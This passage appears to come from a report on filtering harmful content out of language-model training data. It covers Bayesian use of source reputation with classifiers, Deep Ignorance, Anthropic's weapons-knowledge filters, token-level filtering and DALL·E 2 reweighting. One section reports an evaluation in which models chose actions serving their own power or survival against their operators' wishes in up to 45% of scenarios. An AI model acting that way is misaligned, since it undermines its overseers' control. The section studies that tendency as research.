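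Machine labels for web documents are no longer scarce. *propella-1* (2026) describes a small model that labelled about 500 million web documents in roughly 3.5 hours on 3,936 graphics chips. Its developers have published more than three billion sets of labels for well-known training corpora. Each set covers 18 properties of a document. If one of those properties is close enough to the harm being measured, an outside auditor could use it to choose which pages to read and pay only for the human judgements.

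## Combining source evidence with a judgement of each document

A developer who knows a source's harm rate and has a classifier that reads documents can use both at once. The harm rate is the probability that a document is harmful before anyone has read it, and the classifier's verdict raises or lowers that probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Take the earlier classifier, which catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a share p of a source's documents is harmful, a document that the classifier flags is harmful with probability:

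0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of the source's documents that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but that the classifier still flags. For the forums, the result is 0.108 ÷ 0.1168, so 92% of the flagged documents are harmful.

| Group of sources | Before reading | If the classifier flags the document | If the classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
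| Flagged forums | 12% | 92% | 1.4% |
| Large mixed platforms | 0.5% | 31% | 0.05% |
| Other sites | 0.02% | 1.8% | 0.002% |

The documents the classifier flags are nearly always harmful on the forums but nearly always harmless on the other sites. In both groups, a flag multiplies the odds of harm (the number of harmful documents for each harmless one) by 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90. But the odds on the other sites start at about 1 to 5,000, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 56.

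### When the two kinds of evidence overlap

The calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in every source. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether a document is harmful, the probability that the classifier flags it doesn't depend on its source.

Forum slang can easily break the assumption. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the forums' harmless posts instead of 1%, a flagged forum post is harmful with probability 55%, not 92%. A classifier trained on source labels could be much worse, because it might learn to recognise the forums and flag 90% of their posts, whether or not they are harmful. A flag would then add no information, and the probability would still be 12%. A developer who multiplied the odds by 90 anyway would count the evidence from the source twice.

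The classifier in such a combination should therefore learn from document labels, or at least not from the source labels that supply the starting probability. A developer can also skip the formula and measure the probabilities in the table directly by having people read a sample of flagged documents from each group.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares five rules on the running example, assuming that the classifier's error rates are the same everywhere.

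| Rule | Harmful documents removed | Recall | Precision | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the forums | 12,000 | 42% | 12% | 88,000 |
| Remove what the classifier flags | 25,542 | 90% | 20% | 99,716 |
| Do both | 26,742 | 94% | 13% | 186,836 |
| Remove only forum documents that the classifier flags | 10,800 | 38% | 92% | 880 |
| Remove what the classifier flags on forums and platforms | 24,300 | 86% | 44% | 30,730 |

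The last rule does better in every column than blocking the forums. It also requires running the classifier on only 3.1 million documents, because it keeps everything from the other sites. This rule uses the source label to choose which documents to classify, not to decide directly which to remove.

The best rule depends on how many harmless documents the developer would give up to remove one harmful one. Extending the last rule to the other sites removes 1,242 more harmful documents and 68,986 more harmless ones, or about 56 harmless documents for each harmful one. Then blocking the forum posts that the classifier passed removes about 73 harmless documents for each harmful one. So a developer willing to lose 20 harmless documents per harmful one should use the last rule, and one willing to lose 100 should block the forums and run the classifier on everything else. Blocking the forums alone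 is never the best choice if this classifier is available, because it removes forum posts with a 1.4% chance of being harmful and keeps platform documents with a 31% chance.

Most classifiers give a score, so the developer can set a different cut-off for each group. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents gives accurate probabilities for that balanced mixture. A developer willing to lose up to 20 harmless documents for each harmful one removed should remove forum posts that score above 27%, platform documents above 91% and documents from other sites above 99.6%.

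One objection is that this approach may treat two identical posts differently because of where people wrote them, which is hard on a community with an undeserved reputation, such as the readers of a magazine that somebody has listed as pornography. The reply is that the source matters only because classifiers are unreliable, so there will be less reason to consult it as they improve. If a classifier caught 99% of harmful documents and wrongly flagged 1 harmless document in 100,000, a flagged document would have a 95% chance of being harmful even on the other sites.

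### Deep Ignorance: a term list, then a classifier

Several recent filters work in stages, but they mostly combine word lists with classifiers and don't use sources. The best documented is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and was designed to stop a language model from learning facts related to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but close to dangerous topics.

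The first stage uses a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted them from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant, then checked whether each term was related to biological risk. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the data without further checks. This test takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main training data and 90.64% of those in a final training stage with more scientific text.

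The second stage is a small text classifier trained on about 198,000 documents, including expert-labelled papers, papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, and web pages labelled by a language model. It reads only documents that the term list picked out. With the classifier's usual cut-off, the two stages together removed 4.96% of the documents in the final training stage, about half as many as the term list alone. Building and running the whole system took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

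O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The table shows some of their results. In one version of the hazard test, the model sees all four answers together, and in the other it rates each answer separately. Guessing gives 25% on both.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Hazard test, answers together | Hazard test, answers separate | General ability |
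|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Both | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both | Both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All three filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge, and the average score on four general tests barely fell. Small differences between the filters mean little, because one filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one on a test of guessing a passage's last word, a gain that is hard to attribute to removing virology papers.

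The accuracy of the term list is much less certain than its effect. The 98% recall and 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues cited are for this list and come from a test on 30,330 documents. But the web pages in that test came from pages the list had already flagged, so it could not miss a relevant one. The 98% is therefore evidence only about scientific papers, and the list's recall on ordinary web pages is unknown. The same selection lowers the measured precision, since every irrelevant web page in the test counted as a false positive.

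The shares of data removed give a rough estimate of the term list's precision on the real corpus. The term list alone removed 8.42% of the main training data. When O'Brien and colleagues also required a classifier score of at least 50%, the share fell to 0.94%. If the stricter filter removed about the right number of documents, only about 11% of what the term list removed was relevant, which is close to the precision of blocking the forums in the running example.

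The researchers accept that their filters probably have many false positives. Even the two-stage filter removed an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. In a blog post on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, they write that removing so much data with so little effect made them think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That is reasonable for general ability, but losing a rare subject would hardly change scores on tests of general ability.

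### Anthropic's experiment and the limits of synthetic tests

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experiment compared several ways of scoring documents, including a small language model trained on labelled examples, a larger model following written rules, a very fast classifier based on pairs of words, and a list of names that warranted caution.

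They had no labelled documents for testing, so they used a language model to write some. The harmful ones were answers to questions from a hazardous-knowledge test, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The larger model had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small trained model scored 0.94. The larger model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small one. They also tried having the larger model check the documents that the small one had flagged.

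That two-stage filter failed. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the hazardous test than models trained on unfiltered data. The larger model had scored highest in the comparison of classifiers, but an F1 score of 0.96 on synthetic documents was a poor predictor of which filter would work. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and because harm may be hard to define in written rules.

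The small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the hazardous test from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the researchers describe this as a 33% reduction in what the model knew beyond guessing. Both scores have a margin of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

### Filtering out talk about AI

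A term list can also target a topic other than dangerous knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Their two-stage list removed general discussion of AI as well as negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for a later training stage. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of those they had kept.

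They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against its operators' wishes. The model chose that action 45% of the time without filtering and 31% with it. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rate fell from 40% to 22%.

Adding text worked better than removing it. A model trained on unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well chose the bad action 9% of the time. Filtering the data as well gave similar results. But Tice and colleagues had written the synthetic documents about scenarios like those in the first set of questions. They wrote none for the textbook questions, so the 6% result there is better evidence that the effect generalised. For this kind of problem, a developer might do better to leave flagged documents in the data and add examples of good behaviour.

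### What a source stage would add

Neither term list accounts for where a document comes from, so the same words count as much on a sports site as in a virology journal. Suppose 1 in 20 articles in a journal is hazardous, but only 1 in 10,000 answers on a programming forum. If a pair of technical terms is 50 times as common in hazardous documents as in others, a journal article with those terms has a 72% chance of being hazardous, while a forum answer with the same terms has a 0.5% chance.

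Some results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that combining the two would help. Most of the documents that the filters removed from the final training stage came from a collection of scientific papers or from the general web crawl. The researchers read a few of the removed documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and most of these were probably false positives. A higher cut-off for StackExchange would have kept many of them at little risk. The developers already knew which collection each document came from, so setting a separate cut-off would have taken almost no extra work.

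A source stage would improve recall less. It could lower the cut-off for a few specialist journals, but it can't help find hazardous text on a site that nobody suspects.

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that filters documents by both address and text. A blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced 41.4 billion web documents to 39.1 billion. Rules about a document's form reduced these to 34.2 billion, and a small model that scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety reduced them to 23.2 billion. A document must pass every stage, as in the "do both" rule from the running example. The weakness of this rule is that a borderline safety score is treated the same on every site not on the blocklist.

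The pipeline does adjust for subject. Documents that the model classifies as mathematics, science or code skip the rules about form, because formulas often trigger simple rules meant to catch garbled text. With the usual rules and no exceptions, only 12.7 billion documents would have survived that stage instead of 34.2 billion. Li and colleagues also relaxed the rules, so the exception explains only part of the difference. The same approach could make a harm filter more lenient on sources where its false alarms are common.

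### Choosing what to judge: from domains to tokens

All these filters keep or remove whole documents, but a document, like a website, can contain both harmful and harmless text. A 2,000-token page with a harmful passage of 100 tokens has a harm rate of 5%. Removing the page loses 19 harmless tokens for each harmful one, and keeping it leaves the passage in the data. The earlier formulas for precision and recall still apply, with pages in place of sources and tokens in place of documents.

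A developer could judge units as large as a whole domain or as small as a single token. Judging subdomains separates the blogs on a hosting platform. Judging threads suits forums, where hateful posts probably cluster in particular conversations and often make sense only as replies. A page is whatever the crawler saved, which may be one article or an article with 300 comments. Judging passages would let a developer keep the article and drop the comments.

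Judging small units doesn't help much if the filter removes large ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores too high. This rule matches the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning, that a group is positive if any of its members is. A long document has more chunks that could raise a false alarm, so it is more likely to be removed by mistake, just as a large site is more likely to be flagged by mistake.

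In their experiments on medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens and kept the rest of each document in the training data. They tried two methods, neither of which trains the model to predict the medical tokens. The first leaves those tokens in the model's input, and the second replaces them with a placeholder.

They compared this with removing whole documents, using models with 521 million parameters and cutting between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods made models equally worse at predicting medical text, removing tokens did less damage to how well they predicted biology papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, hiding tokens left the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing documents left it about as good as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth.

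Later results favour tokens less clearly. *DETER* compares the two approaches at about 1 billion parameters, with each removing 20% of tokens. The table shows how much worse each filtered model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers. Higher numbers are better for medicine and worse for the other subjects.

| Subject | Whole documents removed | Medical tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|
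| Medicine | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Other subjects | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Hiding tokens did more than twice as much damage to medicine as filtering documents, but also more than twice as much to biology. The ratio between the two is about 3 to 1 for both methods, so on these figures alone, hiding tokens is a stronger filter but not obviously a more selective one. A fair test of precision would tune the document filter until both methods did equal damage to medicine, as Rathi and Radford did with their smaller models.

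### Inheriting labels one level down

Token filters need labels for individual tokens, which are tedious to produce by hand. Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of the topic.

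They also tried inherited labels, where a language model judged whole documents or sentences and each token took the label of the document or sentence it was in. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. Filters built from these classifiers were still effective, but improved less as the models trained on the filtered data grew.

The mixture argument could explain this result. Medical articles contain many ordinary words and phrases that are just as common in other articles, so a classifier can learn that these are weak evidence of medicine. Harmless forum posts may have no such counterparts elsewhere, as was the case with the posts about forum life. Also, a model labelled the documents after reading them, so their labels are much less noisy than ones based on a website's reputation. The result therefore supports inheriting labels from documents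 to tokens more than from websites to documents.

A token filter is also better suited to medical text than to hate speech. Technical terms carry much of the knowledge in a medical text, but a hateful post can consist entirely of ordinary words, and some Stormfront sentences were hateful only in context. Hiding a slur may also leave the rest of the insult intact. For hate speech, the smallest unit worth judging is probably a whole post or a thread.

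### Showing the model less from a source

A developer who is reluctant to delete a source can train the model on only some of the source's documents. In the running example, training on a quarter of the forum documents would include 3,000 harmful ones and 22,000 harmless ones. The developer would still lose about 7 harmless documents for each harmful one removed, the same as with a full block. If that loss is acceptable, blocking all of the forums is better, and if it isn't, the developer should keep all of them.

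Partial sampling makes sense when the first documents from a source are more useful for training than later ones. If a forum has most of the available text in some dialect, its first 10,000 posts may teach a model much more about the dialect than the next 10,000. The same pattern is a reason not to partially sample sources of dangerous instructions, because a model might learn the instructions from the few copies that remain.

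Li and colleagues use weights of this kind to select for quality. The weights make well-written and informative documents more likely to be selected, and also favour variety. They depend on each document's own scores, so a good page isn't penalised for other pages from the same source.

### Repairing the balance after filtering

A developer can also filter first and then give more weight to the kinds of text that the filter made less common. OpenAI did this in 2022 for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filters for sexual and violent images removed about 5% of the training data, and that most of those images broke no rule. The filters also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, compared with 6% for "man". A model trained on filtered data produced almost only men when asked for pictures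 of a chief executive.

OpenAI explains the repair with an example in which half of the photos show cats and half show dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat photos and 75% of the dog photos, two-thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Counting each remaining dog photo twice in training restores the balance.

For real data, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one, using equal numbers from each. An image's weight is then:

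probability of the full dataset ÷ probability of the filtered dataset

A probability of 80% gives a weight of 4. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because a very accurate one would learn exactly what the filter removes instead of detecting only that certain broad kinds of image have become rarer. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values.

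The same method would work for text filtered with a blocklist of websites. If the list had removed a French LGBTQI+ magazine, for instance, similar writing on other sites would get more weight. But reweighting cannot restore a kind of text that has been removed completely, and repeating a few surviving documents many times is a poor substitute for having thousands of different ones. The method can also give extra weight to harmful documents that the filter missed, because they resemble the ones it removed.

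For the next version of the model, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this made the training data larger and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. The change addresses over-removal directly, but it means relying more on safeguards elsewhere in the system.

### Giving the model the source as context

A third option is to keep every document and put its web address or source label before the text during training. The model could then learn that hateful language tends to follow one address and weather reports another. When people use the model, the developer supplies a respectable address or none.

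Chen and colleagues discuss a related method, *conditional training*, which puts a quality marker in front of each document. They point out that the model still learns whatever the documents contain, so someone could still find a way to elicit harmful knowledge. The method is therefore unsuitable for information about weapons but could still be used for matters of tone. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing particular facts.

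Addresses are also poor markers of tone when harm is spread widely. In the running example, 58% of harmful documents come from unflagged sources. A model trained with addresses would learn that hateful comments sometimes follow the address of a respectable newspaper. A marker based on classifying each document would better separate harmful documents from harmless ones.

### When a group rule is enough

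Sometimes the source label alone does better than a classifier. In the earlier corpus where nearly all the harm is on a few sites, blocking those sites removes 94% of the harmful documents and loses 1,400 harmless ones. The classifier alone removes 90% and loses about 99,700. Running it on the remaining sites as well would remove another 1,602 harmful documents, but would lose about 62 harmless documents for each one. A developer willing to lose only 20 harmless documents per harmful one would therefore not run it.

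Biology offers cases of this kind because scientific databases record which organism a sequence comes from. ESM3's developers removed sequences unique to viruses from the training data for the open version of their protein-generating model. Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of the training data for their family of DNA models. Neither team had to judge whether each sequence was dangerous. Removing viral proteins made ESM3 noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, as intended.

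Such a rule has high precision only if the developer aims to remove knowledge of viruses in general. If "harmful" means useful for making a dangerous pathogen, most of the removed sequences are presumably harmless, and some would help people who design vaccines. A forum's reputation has the further disadvantage that it describes the other posts around a given post, whereas a virus's database entry describes the sequence itself.
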